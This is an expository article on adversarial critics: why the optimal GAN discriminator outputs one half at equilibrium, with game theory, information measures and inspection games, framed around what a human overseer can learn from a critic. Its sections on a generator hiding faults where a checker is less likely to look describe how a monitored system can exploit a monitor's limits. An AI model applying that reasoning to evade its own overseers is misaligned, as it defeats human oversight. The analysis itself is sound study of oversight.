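# Why an optimal adversarial critic carries no information at equilibrium

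## Critics, opposed training and equilibrium

An adversarial critic is a machine-learning system rewarded during training for finding fault with the output of another system, the generator. The generator trains alongside it and is rewarded when the critic finds nothing wrong. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the best-known such pair, the generative adversarial network (GAN), in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), and tested it on small images of handwritten digits, faces and everyday objects.

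In theory, if adversarial training fully succeeds, the best possible critic gives the same answer, "one half", to every image. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use such a critic to check a system's work, though people disagree about how serious it is. Understanding the disagreement requires knowing how the training works, a little game theory, and what it means for an answer to carry information.

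### The training loop

The generator in a GAN is a neural network that turns random numbers into a sample, such as a picture. The critic, or discriminator, is a second network that takes a picture and estimates the probability that it came from a collection of real ones and not from the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Cohen and Giryes (2022), in *Generative Adversarial Networks*, describe the same contest round by round. The police catch a flood of false notes, and the criminals find out how and switch to printers that get the weight right. The police then look harder and see that the new notes have a different texture near the corners, and the cycle continues.

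One round of the real procedure goes like this.

1. Draw a batch of real examples from the training data.
2. Draw a batch of random numbers and run them through the generator, which gives an equally large batch of generated samples.
3. Adjust the discriminator's parameters slightly, so that its outputs go up on the real batch and down on the generated one.
4. Draw fresh random numbers, generate new samples, and adjust the generator's parameters slightly, so that the discriminator's outputs on those samples go up.

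The steps then repeat. Let x be a real example, z the random numbers, G(z) the generated sample and D the discriminator's output. Step 3 pushes up the average of log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z))), and step 4 pushes down log(1 − D(G(z))), the part that the generator can affect. Suppose the discriminator gives 0.9 to a real picture and 0.2 to a generated one. Its score on the pair is log 0.9 + log 0.8, about −0.33 (the best possible score is 0). If the generator improves until its picture gets 0.6, the discriminator's score falls to about −1.02.

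Designers can train the discriminator for several steps per generator step. Goodfellow and colleagues used one, the option that takes the least computation. They did not train the discriminator to its optimum in each round because that would take too much computation and, on a finite set of examples, the discriminator would overfit, learning quirks of those particular examples.

Step 4 uses no real pictures. All the generator's information about real pictures comes through the discriminator's gradient, which measures how the discriminator's output would change if the generated picture changed slightly. For this reason Goodfellow, in his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), suggested that the discriminator can be thought of as a teacher as much as an adversary. In the standard account, which the technical history *Image Generation Models* (2026) repeats, the discriminator is used only during training,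 and the generator alone makes the pictures afterwards.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

Each network's success depends on the other's parameters, so game theory describes the situation better than ordinary optimisation does. A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs that measure how well each player does under every combination of strategies. In a zero-sum game the payoffs add to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any alternative against the other player's strategy. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) defines a Nash equilibrium as a combination of strategies in which every player's choice is a best response to the rest, so nobody gains by changing alone.

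Matching pennies is the standard small example. Two players each turn a coin to heads or tails in secret and then reveal them together. If the coins match, the first player (call her the matcher) wins a penny from the second, and if they differ she loses one. Her payoffs are these, and the other player's are the same with the signs reversed:

| | Other player: heads | Other player: tails |
|---|---|---|
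| **Matcher: heads** | +1 | −1 |
| **Matcher: tails** | −1 | +1 |

A player who always plays heads, or always plays tails, uses a pure strategy. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium here, because in every cell of the table the loser would have done better by choosing the other side of the coin. *Zero Sum Games* (Rubinstein, 2005) shows the same problem by calculating what each side can guarantee. With pure strategies, the matcher can guarantee herself only −1, while her opponent can guarantee only that she gets no more than +1, so the two values differ.

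They meet once the players may randomise. A mixed strategy picks among the pure strategies at random, with fixed probabilities. If the matcher shows heads half the time, she breaks even on average whatever her opponent does. If she shows heads 60% of the time, an opponent who notices can play tails every time and win an average of a fifth of a penny per round from her. The same holds for him, so the only equilibrium is for both to toss fairly, and the average payoff is zero. Zero is the value of the game, the average payoff each player can secure by playing optimally. Against an opponent who tosses fairly, the matcher averages zero whatever she plays, so tossing fairly earns her no more than always showing heads or tails, but it leaves him nothing to exploit.

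The best mix of strategies need not be fifty-fifty. Holzman (2012), in *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games*, gives a game in which the row player's payoffs are 8 and 3 in the top row and 1 and 5 in the bottom row. If she always plays the same row, the most she can guarantee is 3, from the top row. Choosing the row by a fair coin toss guarantees her an average of 4, and playing the top row with probability 4/9 guarantees an average of 37/9, about 4.1. The column player can hold her to 37/9 by mixing his columns, so that is the value of the game. Von Neumann proved that every zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a value once mixed strategies are allowed.

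In the GAN's game, the strategies are settings of the two networks' parameters, and the discriminator's payoff is the score in the training loop. In the version theorists analyse, the generator's payoff is the same score with its sign reversed. Early in training, however, the generated pictures are so bad that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and the generator's part of the score barely changes whatever the generator does. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which gives it a strong signal when it is losing and, they argued, leaves the fixed point unchanged. The tutorial points out that this game is no longer zero-sum.

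A discriminator that outputs 0.5 for every picture is one fixed network, so it plays a pure strategy and does not toss a coin. Barnett (2018), in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, explains that a mixed strategy in a GAN would be a probability distribution over whole parameter settings, that is, a random choice of which network to play. A critic that may only answer "fault" or "no fault" cannot give an intermediate answer, so randomising between the two becomes relevant.

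Osborne and Rubinstein stress that Nash equilibrium is a static idea. It identifies stable combinations of strategies but doesn't explain how anybody would arrive at one. Players may not reach an equilibrium, as in their traveller's dilemma. Two people each name a sum between $180 and $300. Both receive the lower sum, and whoever named more hands $5 to the other. From any shared figure above $180, naming a dollar less gains $4, so the only equilibrium is for both to name $180. Yet of the 21,000 students of game theory who answered the question online, 22% said 180 and 43% said 300, perhaps because many of them cared about more than the money. Even with a proof that a pair of strategies is an equilibrium, we need evidence about two actual players, or two networks, to know whether they have reached it.

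### What it is to carry information

If a smoke alarm gives the same reading in every room, whether silent or sounding, nobody can learn from it whether a particular room is on fire.

A signal is informative about something if its value changes what an observer should believe about that thing. This requires some reading to be more likely in one state of affairs than in another. Suppose one room in a thousand has smoke in it, and an alarm sounds in 90% of smoky rooms and 5% of clear ones. When it sounds, the chance of smoke rises from 0.1% to about 1.8%. An alarm that sounds in every room leaves the chance at 0.1%. So does an alarm that sounds at random in half the rooms, regardless of smoke, even though its readings vary.

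The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* describes the discriminator's task as estimating the probability that its input is real, assuming that half of its inputs are. Before it sees an input, the correct estimate is therefore one half. If it still outputs one half after seeing the input, the input has not changed its estimate.

### Three questions about one critic

"The critic carries no information" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement comes from running them together.

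The mathematical result concerns the narrowest reading of the claim, which is about what one can learn about a single output, such as a picture or an answer, from the critic's verdict on it. At equilibrium the critic gives every output the same verdict, so the verdict doesn't help sort good outputs from bad.

We can also learn about the generator from equilibrium, but how much depends on how capable the discriminator is. Suppose the best forensic laboratory in the world cannot tell a forger's notes from the mint's. Its verdict on any one note is worthless, but its failure shows that the forger is very good. A village constable's failure would show much less. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, say that the generator "wins" when the discriminator can do no better than random guessing, and they found it unclear what to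 conclude from a win. The original theory implies that, with a large enough discriminator and enough examples, the generator's pictures follow nearly the same distribution as the real ones. Arora and colleagues showed that with realistic limits on the discriminator's size and the number of examples, the generator can win while the two distributions are far apart.

A critic can provide more than verdicts. It may give reasons, it has internal features (quantities the network computes on the way to its answer) that somebody could inspect, and it has a record from training. In the forgery story, the police have a file showing that early notes failed on weight and later ones on the texture of the corners. The current notes have neither fault, but the file still shows what kind of mistakes this forger makes and how closely the police were looking. A GAN's discriminator produces similar information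 during training. The tutorial describes the discriminator as estimating, for each possible picture, the ratio of the picture's probability among real pictures to its probability among generated ones. Before equilibrium those ratios differ from one, and they show where the generator makes too much or too little of something.

### The overseer as a third party

The overseer is the human who watches the game from outside and must decide whether to trust the generator. The overseer receives no reward in the game, and training sets the critic against the generator, not against the overseer. Training rewards a discriminator for labelling pictures correctly and gives it nothing for keeping the overseer uninformed, so its constant output of one half at equilibrium is not concealment. The generator has removed the differences that the discriminator could have reported. Training also doesn't reward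 the critic for being useful to the overseer, who has to rely on whatever information the contest happens to produce.

The overseer is also distinct from the judge, the person or model that scores each round. GAN training needs no judge because the procedure records which batch each picture came from, but other contests do. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), one language model acts as both the attacker, which writes prompts to provoke unsafe answers, and the defender, which answers them. A separate reward model rates each exchange from −1 to 1. The attacker is the critic, and the reward model is the judge. An overseer who relies on the outcome also relies on the judge's ratings.

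There are four main views of what an overseer can still learn from a critic at equilibrium. The most pessimistic is that the critic gives the overseer no information about any particular output, because it answers at random or always gives the same answer. Other researchers treat equilibrium as the guarantee, because their goal is a generator that the best critic cannot fault. *MAGIC* (2026), which trains an attacking language model against a defending one, has a theorem of this type. A third group holds that a critic is worth having only if its designers build it to stay informative, even if that makes the contest less purely adversarial. Supporters of debate between AI systems, in which two systems argue opposite sides before a judge, think the overseer should look at the argument, not the verdict.

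## Why the best critic ends up answering one half to everything

All four views start from a theorem that Goodfellow and colleagues proved for GANs. The proof first finds the best critic for a fixed generator, then finds the generator that does best against its own best critic. A small example illustrates both steps.

Suppose a collection of pet photographs consists of 50% dogs, 30% cats and 20% rabbits. A generator makes pictures that are individually flawless, but 20% of them show dogs, 30% cats and 50% rabbits. The only clue to a picture's origin is therefore the animal in it. Write p_data(x) for the share of animal x among the real pictures and p_g(x) for its share among the generated ones. (Real images vary continuously, so for them these shares become probability densities and the sums below become integrals.)

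### The best critic against a fixed generator

The critic's average score in the training loop is the sum, over the three animals, of

p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)).

The proof assumes a critic that can give any value to any output. Its value for dogs then has no effect on its score for cats, and we can maximise each term separately. For dogs the term is 0.5 log D + 0.2 log(1 − D). Setting D to 0.9 gives −0.51 and setting it to 0.5 gives −0.49, and the best value lies in between. In general, a log y + b log(1 − y) has slope a/y − b/(1 − y). The slope is positive for small y, falls as y grows, and reaches zero when a(1 − y) = by, which means y = a/(a + b). So the optimal discriminator is

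D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)).

It gives 0.5/0.7, about 0.71, to dogs (a score of −0.42 on that term), 0.5 to cats and about 0.29 to rabbits.

Counting gives the same numbers. In a pile of 100 real pictures and 100 generated ones, suppose 50 of the real pictures and 20 of the generated ones show dogs. A dog picture picked at random from the pile is then real with probability 50/70.

The score D* gives a picture depends on how often that picture appears in the real data compared with the generator's output, not on its quality. Each rabbit in the example is flawless and gets 0.29 only because the generator makes too many rabbits. An overseer who read the score as a measure of quality would look for a defect in the picture and find none.

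### How well the best critic can sort

We can turn D* into a yes/no verdict by calling a picture real if its score is above one half and generated if it is below. In the mixed pile of 200, that rule gets the 50 real dogs and the 50 generated rabbits right. The 60 cats score exactly one half, so we have to guess, which gets about 30 of them right. The total is about 130 out of 200, or 65%, and no other rule based on the pictures does better.

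There is a general formula behind this figure. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. Here it is 0.3, since a real picture shows a dog with probability 0.5 and a generated one with probability 0.2. A critic that calls every picture in some set A real, and everything else generated, is right with probability 1/2 + (P_data(A) − P_g(A))/2. The best choice of A makes the difference in brackets as large as it can be, which is the total variation distance by definition. So

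best accuracy = 1/2 + (total variation distance)/2.

*Mimic and Classify* (2018) uses this result in a statistical test and describes it as folklore. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) derives it for GANs from the formula for D*.

We can also measure in bits how much a picture reveals about its source. Before we look at a picture from the mixed pile, its source is as uncertain as a fair coin toss, which is one bit of uncertainty. Seeing a cat leaves the full bit. Seeing a dog or a rabbit moves the odds to 71 to 29, which leaves 0.863 bits. Dogs and rabbits together make up 70% of the pile, so on average 0.904 bits remain, and a picture carries about 0.096 bits about its source. A critic that is right 65% of the time gets less than a tenth of the information that a label naming the source would give.

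These figures assume that half the pile is real and half is generated. *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* (2014) gives the formula for other mixtures, which can behave quite differently. Suppose nine pictures in ten are real. The best critic then gives 0.96 to dogs, 0.90 to cats and 0.78 to rabbits. All three scores are above one half, so the most accurate yes/no verdict is "real" every time. The scores still carry information, but the verdict carries none, even though the generator is as far off as before. An overseer who faces a rare kind of fault should therefore ask for the scores.

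### The generator's side

Now let the generator change, and assume that it always faces its best critic. Putting D* into the score gives

C(G) = average over real pictures of log[p_data/(p_data + p_g)] + average over generated pictures of log[p_g/(p_data + p_g)].

Let m be the even mixture of the two distributions, (p_data + p_g)/2. Each denominator is 2m, so each logarithm splits into log(p_data/m) − log 2 or log(p_g/m) − log 2. The two −log 2 terms add up to −log 4. What is left is a pair of Kullback-Leibler divergences. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from Q is the average, over outputs drawn from P, of log(P/Q); it is never negative, and it is zero only if P and Q are the same. Half the sum of the pair is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, JSD for short, which gives

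C(G) = −log 4 + 2 JSD(p_data, p_g).

The JSD runs from 0 to log 2, so the best critic's score runs from −log 4, about −1.386, up to 0. The JSD is also the quantity calculated above for the pet pictures. That was 0.096 bits, or 0.066 in natural units, so the best critic's score there is −1.386 + 2 × 0.066, about −1.253. A generator facing its best critic can therefore lower the score only by reducing the information that its pictures carry about where they came from. The score is lowest when that information is zero, which requires p_g = p_data. The formula for D* then gives p_data/(2p_data), or one half, for every picture.

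| | Too many rabbits | Matched to the collection |
|---|---|---|
| D* for dogs, cats, rabbits | 0.71, 0.50, 0.29 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| Total variation distance | 0.3 | 0 |
| Best possible accuracy | 65% | 50% |
| Information per picture | 0.096 bits | 0 bits |
| Best critic's score | −1.253 | −1.386 |

In game theory terms, −log 4 is the value of the game. A critic that outputs one half for everything scores log ½ + log ½ = −log 4 whatever the generator does, and no critic can score higher against a generator that matches the data. The output is one half because training mixes real and generated pictures in equal numbers. If training mixed nine real pictures with each generated one, the best critic against a perfect generator would output 0.9 for everything.

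The theorem also follows from the generator's incentives. If the critic stays fixed at 0.71, 0.50 and 0.29, the generator does best by making only dogs, because, as Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) point out in *Wasserstein GAN*, the best reply to a fixed discriminator is to put everything on the outputs with the highest scores. The best critic then lowers dogs to 0.5/1.5, or one third, and raises cats and rabbits to 1, so the generator should switch again. The pair can only be stable if everything the generator makes gets the same score and nothing else gets a higher one. A constant D* means that p_data is a fixed multiple of p_g, and since both sum to one, the multiple is one and the constant is one half. Whatever the formula for the score, a critic that scores some of the generator's possible outputs above others gives the generator a reason to change, which is why flat critics also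 turn up in games with other losses.

Biau, Sangnier and colleagues (2018), in *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs*, are unimpressed by the perfect match. They call it "a very special case, which is of no interest", because real data are usually too complex for any available generator to reproduce. It is worth seeing how much of the result survives without it. Suppose the generator cannot draw rabbits but can mix dogs and cats in any proportion. Its best choice is 62.5% dogs and 37.5% cats, and the best critic then gives 0.44 to both, and 1 to rabbits. The critic can still sort the mixed pile with 60% accuracy, because a rabbit is always real. But its scores on the generator's own pictures are all the same, so they don't help an overseer choose among them. The useful part is the 1 for rabbits, which shows what the generator leaves out, and the overseer would only see it by running the critic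 on real pictures. (All this still assumes a critic large enough to represent D*.)

### Flat and undetermined critics under other losses

*ROAD* (2026), which compresses a slow text-to-image model into one that generates an image in a single step, still trains its critic with the original loss. Other designs change the loss, and the best critic at equilibrium then takes a different form.

*Energy-Based Generative Adversarial Networks* (Zhao, Mathieu and LeCun, 2016) describes a critic that gives each picture an "energy", a number that should be low for real pictures and high for generated ones. Its loss is the energy of a real picture plus the amount by which the energy of a generated one falls short of a margin m. Against the unmatched pet generator, the best critic gives dogs an energy of 0 and rabbits an energy of m. Cats are equally common on both sides, so any energy from 0 to m gives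 the same loss. Once the generator matches the collection, this is true of every animal. The generator seeks low energies and would shift towards any animals that had them, so the energy must be constant at equilibrium. The paper proves that any constant from 0 to m will do. An overseer could learn something from the 0.44 in the rabbitless example because it differs from one half, but the constant here is arbitrary.

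This mattered to Zhao and colleagues because they wanted to use the critic afterwards to classify handwritten digits. They called the critic at convergence a "flat energy surface". To avoid this, they lowered the margin from 16 to zero over the first 60,000 training steps, then stopped training the generator and trained the critic alone for another 120,000. With 100 labelled digits, this critic misclassified an average of 1.04% of test digits over 15 runs, against 1.36% for the same network without the adversarial phase. They credit this modest gain to the generated samples the critic was trained on during the adversarial phase.

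The Wasserstein GAN of Arjovsky and colleagues removes the logarithms. Its critic may output any number, and it is trained to maximize its average output on real pictures minus its average output on generated ones. To stop the critic from increasing this difference just by scaling up its outputs, the method allows only functions whose outputs on any two inputs differ by no more than the distance between those inputs. The maximum is then the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of work (probability moved, times the distance moved) needed to turn one distribution into the other. When the distributions match, the two averages are equal for every critic. A critic that gives dogs 3 and rabbits −1 scores zero, and so does one that gives everything 0. Every permitted critic is therefore optimal, and the objective no longer determines which one training produces.

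An uneven critic like this can't be part of an equilibrium, because the generator would switch to making only dogs. But the critic gains nothing by giving every picture the same score. Meanwhile, the overseer sees dogs scoring well above rabbits and can't tell from the scores that the gap is left over from an earlier stage of training and doesn't indicate which pictures are generated.

A third design, the relativistic loss, scores the critic only on the difference between its outputs for a generated picture and a real one. *GAS* (2025) uses this loss to improve a numerical solver for diffusion models, the image generators that turn noise into a picture step by step. Adding 10 to all the critic's outputs leaves every difference unchanged, so the overall level of its scores is arbitrary throughout training. When the distribution of generated pictures matches that of real ones, any gap between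 two scores is as likely to favor the generated picture as the real one, and the loss penalizes a wrong gap more than it rewards a right one. The best critic therefore gives every picture the same score, which can be any number.

### Inputs that neither distribution contains

The abstract of the 2014 paper gives D as one half "everywhere", but Goodfellow and colleagues note in the proof that the discriminator need not be defined outside the outputs that the data or the generator can produce. *A Mathematical Introduction to Generative Adversarial Nets (GAN)* (2020) accordingly restates the theorem with D = 1/2 only where the real data lie.

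Neither the collection nor the generator contains any fish, so if the pet critic is shown a picture of one, the fish's term in the score is 0 × log D + 0 × log(1 − D), which is zero whatever D is. The critic's objective therefore doesn't determine its score for a fish. A score above one half would give the generator a reason to produce fish, but any score from 0 to one half is compatible with equilibrium. (For the energy-based critic, Zhao and colleagues allow any value in the range in such regions, though by the same reasoning an energy below the constant would attract the generator.) A trained network will still output some number for a fish, and the number will depend on its architecture and on what it happened to learn about dogs and cats. So if the generator starts to produce something new after training, the old critic's score for it, whether 0.05 or 0.5, is not evidence of whether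 there is a fault.

### The opposite extreme: a perfect critic

Google says in its course on GANs that an optimal discriminator "doesn't provide enough information for the generator to make progress". This describes a critic that separates real from generated pictures without error, which is the reverse of the situation in the theorem, although the two sound alike.

*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) explains how a discriminator can separate real pictures from generated ones almost perfectly. Suppose a generator turns 100 random numbers into a 64 by 64 pixel picture in three colours, which takes 12,288 numbers to describe. Its pictures can vary in at most 100 independent directions, so they fill only a thin surface within the space of all possible pictures. There is good evidence that real photographs also lie close to a thin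 surface. Two such surfaces will almost never coincide over any stretch. Like two sheets of paper that cut through each other, they meet at most along a line, which a point picked at random on either sheet will miss. There is then a discriminator that outputs 1 on practically all real pictures and 0 on practically all generated ones, and it is constant around nearly every one of them.

Here the critic's output contains the full bit of information about each picture's source, but the generator learns from the slope of that output, which is zero where the output is constant. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that, under the original loss, the generator's gradient shrinks to zero as the critic approaches the perfect one. To test this in practice, they trained a standard image GAN for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data, froze the generator each time, and trained a new discriminator against it from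 scratch. The discriminator's accuracy went to 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even against the generator from the 25th pass, whose pictures were very good. The generator's gradient fell by up to five orders of magnitude within 4,000 steps.

The alternative generator loss, log D(G(z)), avoids the vanishing gradient, but Arjovsky and Bottou found that the generator's updates have infinite variance if the critic is the perfect one plus random noise. They concede that their assumption about the noise is too strong. However, in their experiments the gradients grew larger and noisier as the critic improved, and the resulting updates made the pictures visibly worse.

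A perfect critic is also less useful to an overseer than it looks. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of real data spread along a vertical line and generated data spread along a parallel line at distance θ. However small θ is, a perfect discriminator exists, the total variation distance is 1, and the JSD is log 2, its maximum. All three change only when θ reaches zero. The discriminator succeeds equally well however far the generator is from the real data, so the overseer learns that the generator is imperfect but not how imperfect. The Wasserstein distance in this example is θ, so it shrinks steadily as the lines approach, and its critic keeps a usable slope throughout. This is why Arjovsky and colleagues recommend training that critic to its optimum.

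A critic can perfectly separate the real and generated images it trains on even when there is no difference to detect. D* is defined by the two distributions, but a network trains on finite samples. Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, point out that finite sets of real and generated images will, with probability one, have no image in common, even if the two distributions are identical. A large enough discriminator can therefore learn which set each image belongs to and output 1 or 0 where the theorem gives one half. On new images from identical distributions, it would be right half the time, by the accuracy formula. An overseer should therefore count a critic's successes only on images it did not train on.

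Designers now commonly penalise the critic's slope to keep it from separating real and generated samples perfectly. For instance, *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025) describes a discriminator with billions of parameters as "prone to collapse", and its training method penalises the discriminator for giving different outputs to a real sample and a slightly noisy copy of it. A critic that outputs one half for everything incurs no such penalty, so the penalty leaves the equilibrium unchanged.

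## What a randomising critic reveals

At the GAN's equilibrium, the discriminator gives every picture the same score, without any randomness. Many other critics have limited time and must choose what to look at, or must answer yes or no. In these games the best play can be random, and whether an overseer can learn anything from the critic depends on what the critic chooses at random.

### Why the critic has to mix

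Suppose a generator writes a program with two parts, A and B, and hides one fault in it. The critic has time to check only one part, and it always finds a fault in the part it checks. A fault that it misses does damage: 3 if it is in A, and 1 if it is in B. The critic loses whatever the damage is and the generator gains it, so the game is zero-sum. The damage in each case is:

| | Fault in A | Fault in B |
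|---|---|---|
| **Critic checks A** | 0 | 1 |
| **Critic checks B** | 3 | 0 |

If the critic always checks A, where a fault would be worse, the generator should hide the fault in B. The critic should then check B, the generator should move the fault to A, and the critic should go back to A. As in matching pennies, one of the two always has a reason to change, so no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium.

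When both sides randomise, any two options that a player mixes at equilibrium must do equally well on average against the opponent's mix. If one did better, the player would gain by choosing it every time. Each player's probabilities must therefore leave the other player indifferent, and we use this condition to find them.

Let c be the probability that the critic checks A. A fault in A does damage 3(1 − c) on average, since it gets through only when the critic checks B. A fault in B does damage c on average. The generator is indifferent when 3(1 − c) = c, which gives c = 3/4. Let g be the probability that the generator hides the fault in A. Checking A lets through damage of 1 − g on average, and checking B lets through 3g. These are equal when g = 1/4. Either way the average damage is 3/4, which is the value of the game. The critic finds the fault when both sides pick the same part, which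 has probability 3/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8.

So the critic makes three quarters of its checks on A, although the fault is there only a quarter of the time. An overseer who assumed that the critic checks most where faults are most common would wrongly conclude that most faults are in A. The critic checks A often because a missed fault there does more harm, and this frequent checking keeps faults in A rare.

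If a fault does damage a in A and b in B, the critic checks A with probability a/(a + b), and the generator hides the fault there with probability b/(a + b). If the damage in A rises from 3 to 6, the critic checks A 6/7 of the time and the generator hides the fault there 1/7 of the time. The critic then finds only 24% of the faults, down from 37.5%, though it is no worse at checking.

The critic could publish its probability of 3/4 without losing anything, because the generator's expected payoff is the same for both hiding places. The generator would gain only from information about which part the critic will check this time.

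### Random checks and random verdicts

The critic chooses at random where to look, but what it finds there depends on the program. To see how much this is worth to an overseer, suppose that half of all programs are sound and the other half have one fault, hidden as above. (The critic loses nothing on a sound program whichever part it checks, so the equilibrium probabilities stay the same.)

| What the overseer knows | Chance of a fault | Average damage from accepting the program |
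|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 0.75 |
| The critic checked A and found nothing | 43% | 0.43 |
| The critic checked B and found nothing | 20% | 0.60 |
| The critic found a fault | 100% | 3 or 1, depending on the part |

Finding no fault in B lowers the chance of a fault more than finding none in A, because the generator usually hides faults in B. But any remaining fault must then be in A, so the average damage is still higher than after finding none in A. If the critic reports only "no fault found", without naming the part, the overseer should put the chance of a fault at 38%. The overseer can make a better estimate by asking which part the critic checked.

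A critic that checks nothing could announce a fault at random in 3 programs out of 16. The checking critic announces faults at the same rate, since half the programs are faulty and it finds 3/8 of the faults. Counting verdicts would therefore never distinguish the two, even though the random critic's verdict leaves the chance of a fault at 50%, whether or not it announces one. Following up a few of the announced faults would tell them apart, because every fault the checking critic announces is real, while only half of the programs the random critic flags are faulty.

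Real checks also miss faults. If each check misses one fault in five, then by the same calculation the critic checks A 7/8 of the time, while the generator still hides the fault in A a quarter of the time. The critic finds a quarter of the faults, and the average damage rises to 0.9. A clean result is still evidence, though weaker than before.

### Inspection games

Game theorists call problems like this inspection games. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) describes the general form, in which an inspectorate verifies that an operator keeps to agreed rules. The operator may have an interest in breaking them, and the inspectorate has the resources to verify only partially. Ticket inspectors on trains are in this position, and so is the International Atomic Energy Agency when it checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to military use.

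Avenhaus and Krieger separate these games from quality control, where faults happen by accident. The difference changes the critic's best plan. If accidents put the fault in A or B with equal chance, the critic should always check A, and the average damage is 0.5. A generator that adapts to this plan will put the fault in B, so always checking A lets through damage of 1 every time.

*Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) treats the inspector's problem as an extension of a statistical hypothesis test. The inspector can raise a false alarm or miss a violation, as in any test, but must also decide strategically how to allocate limited inspections. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) models policing with the same two elements. Officers and thieves choose their locations at random, and the model then counts how often the justice system is right or wrong.

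Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, studied a game between drivers who may speed and police who may enforce the limit, and worked out how the rates of speeding and patrolling each depend on the other side's payoffs. In an invented example, speeding saves a driver time worth 1 and a ticket costs 10, so drivers are indifferent when the police patrol a tenth of the time. A patrol costs the police 1 and they lose 4 when a speeder gets away, so they are indifferent when a quarter of drivers speed.

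If the fine doubles to 20, the patrol rate halves to one in twenty, and a quarter of drivers still speed. Reducing speeding requires changing the payoffs of the police. If a patrol costs 0.5, for example, one driver in eight speeds. Tsebelis proved the general result that, at equilibrium, a higher penalty leaves the frequency of violations unchanged and lowers the frequency of enforcement. He accepts that a higher fine may well reduce speeding at first, until the police notice and patrol less.

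Tsebelis uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating an opponent's choices as if they were natural events like the weather. The name refers to the castaway who found a footprint and realised he wasn't alone. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, wrote that Tsebelis's criticism of policy analysis had survived extensive commentary.

An overseer can make the same mistake with a critic that loses some reward for each check. Suppose the overseer doubles the generator's penalty for getting caught and leaves the critic's rewards alone. If the pair settles into the new equilibrium, the critic checks half as often and reports half as many faults. The generator's work still has as many faults as before, so the overseer would be wrong to take the drop in reports as an improvement.

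Players in such a game don't have to randomise. Tsebelis notes that the same frequencies can arise when many officers and drivers each make a definite choice based on their own payoffs, or when players switch to whatever has been giving higher payoffs. So a group of critics could look random to an overseer even if each follows a fixed rule.

The inspector can sometimes do better by committing to a rate in advance, which Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir call leadership. In the traffic example, suppose the police announce that they will patrol slightly more than a tenth of the time, and drivers believe them. Speeding then has a negative average payoff, so nobody speeds. The police's average loss is just over 0.1 per round, compared with 1 at the equilibrium without commitment. But once nobody speeds, the police would rather stay at home. A critic rewarded round by round in training has the same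 incentive to stop checking, so an overseer who wants a steady rate of checking has to impose it.

All of this depends on checks being scarce or taking effort. A critic that can check both A and B without effort checks both every time and finds every fault. Similarly, in the traffic game, the share of drivers who speed falls towards zero as patrols become free.

### Mixed strategies for neural networks

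Unlike the inspector in an inspection game, a GAN's discriminator looks at every picture it receives. But a network of limited size may be unable to produce the constant output the theorem requires, and the equilibrium can then involve randomising again. Arora and colleagues give rock-paper-scissors as a simple game with no pure equilibrium, and they build a small GAN that behaves similarly.

The real data in this GAN are three points spaced evenly around a circle. The generator can produce only one point, at any angle. The discriminator gives a score of 1 at one angle, which it chooses, and the score falls quickly to nearly 0 on either side. It tries to maximise its average score on the real points minus its score on the generated one. Its best reply is to put the peak on a real point far from the generated one. The generator's best reply is to move its point to the peak, and the discriminator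 then moves the peak to another real point. Arora and colleagues proved that this process never settles.

The generator and discriminator don't settle in a second version either, where the generator has three points and could copy the data exactly. If all three points start in the same place, the discriminator puts its three peaks on the other two real points, so one of those gets at least two peaks. All three generator points then move there, and the cycle repeats.

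The first version has a mixed equilibrium. The generator picks each of the three real points with probability 1/3, which reproduces the data. The discriminator places its peak on each real point with probability 1/3, which leaves the generator indifferent. In any one round, the discriminator scores one point 1 and the other two nearly 0. An overseer who saw only that round would think the discriminator had found something wrong with two of the three. Over many rounds, each point's score averages about 1/3, and the scores are unrelated to which points were generated. The discriminator has to randomise only because its design always gives it a peak somewhere, and one that could score every point 1/3 would do just as well without randomising.

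For larger networks, Barnett relies on a theorem by Glicksberg. It guarantees an equilibrium in which each side picks its network at random, provided that both parameter sets are closed and bounded and the payoffs are continuous. The theorem doesn't limit how many networks each side must choose among, and there could be far too many to train.

In a GAN, picking one of several generators at random and sampling a picture from it just gives another distribution over pictures. Mixing discriminators is less simple because the score uses logarithms. Suppose the generator matches the data, and the discriminator picks at random between giving 0.9 to every picture and giving 0.1 to every picture. Either choice scores log 0.9 + log 0.1, about −2.41, while giving every picture the average, 0.5, scores about −1.39. The logarithm is concave, so averaging the outputs always scores at least as well as drawing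 one of them at random, and a discriminator that can output the average gains nothing by randomising.

This is why only the generator randomises in Arora and colleagues' main result. They start from generators that each make essentially one picture. Drawing a real picture at random and using the generator that makes it would reproduce the data, but this takes infinitely many generators. A discriminator with p parameters has only a limited number of meaningfully different settings, so a random sample of generators, with a size roughly proportional to p, is enough to fool every such discriminator within a chosen tolerance. In this approximate equilibrium, the discriminator outputs one half for everything.

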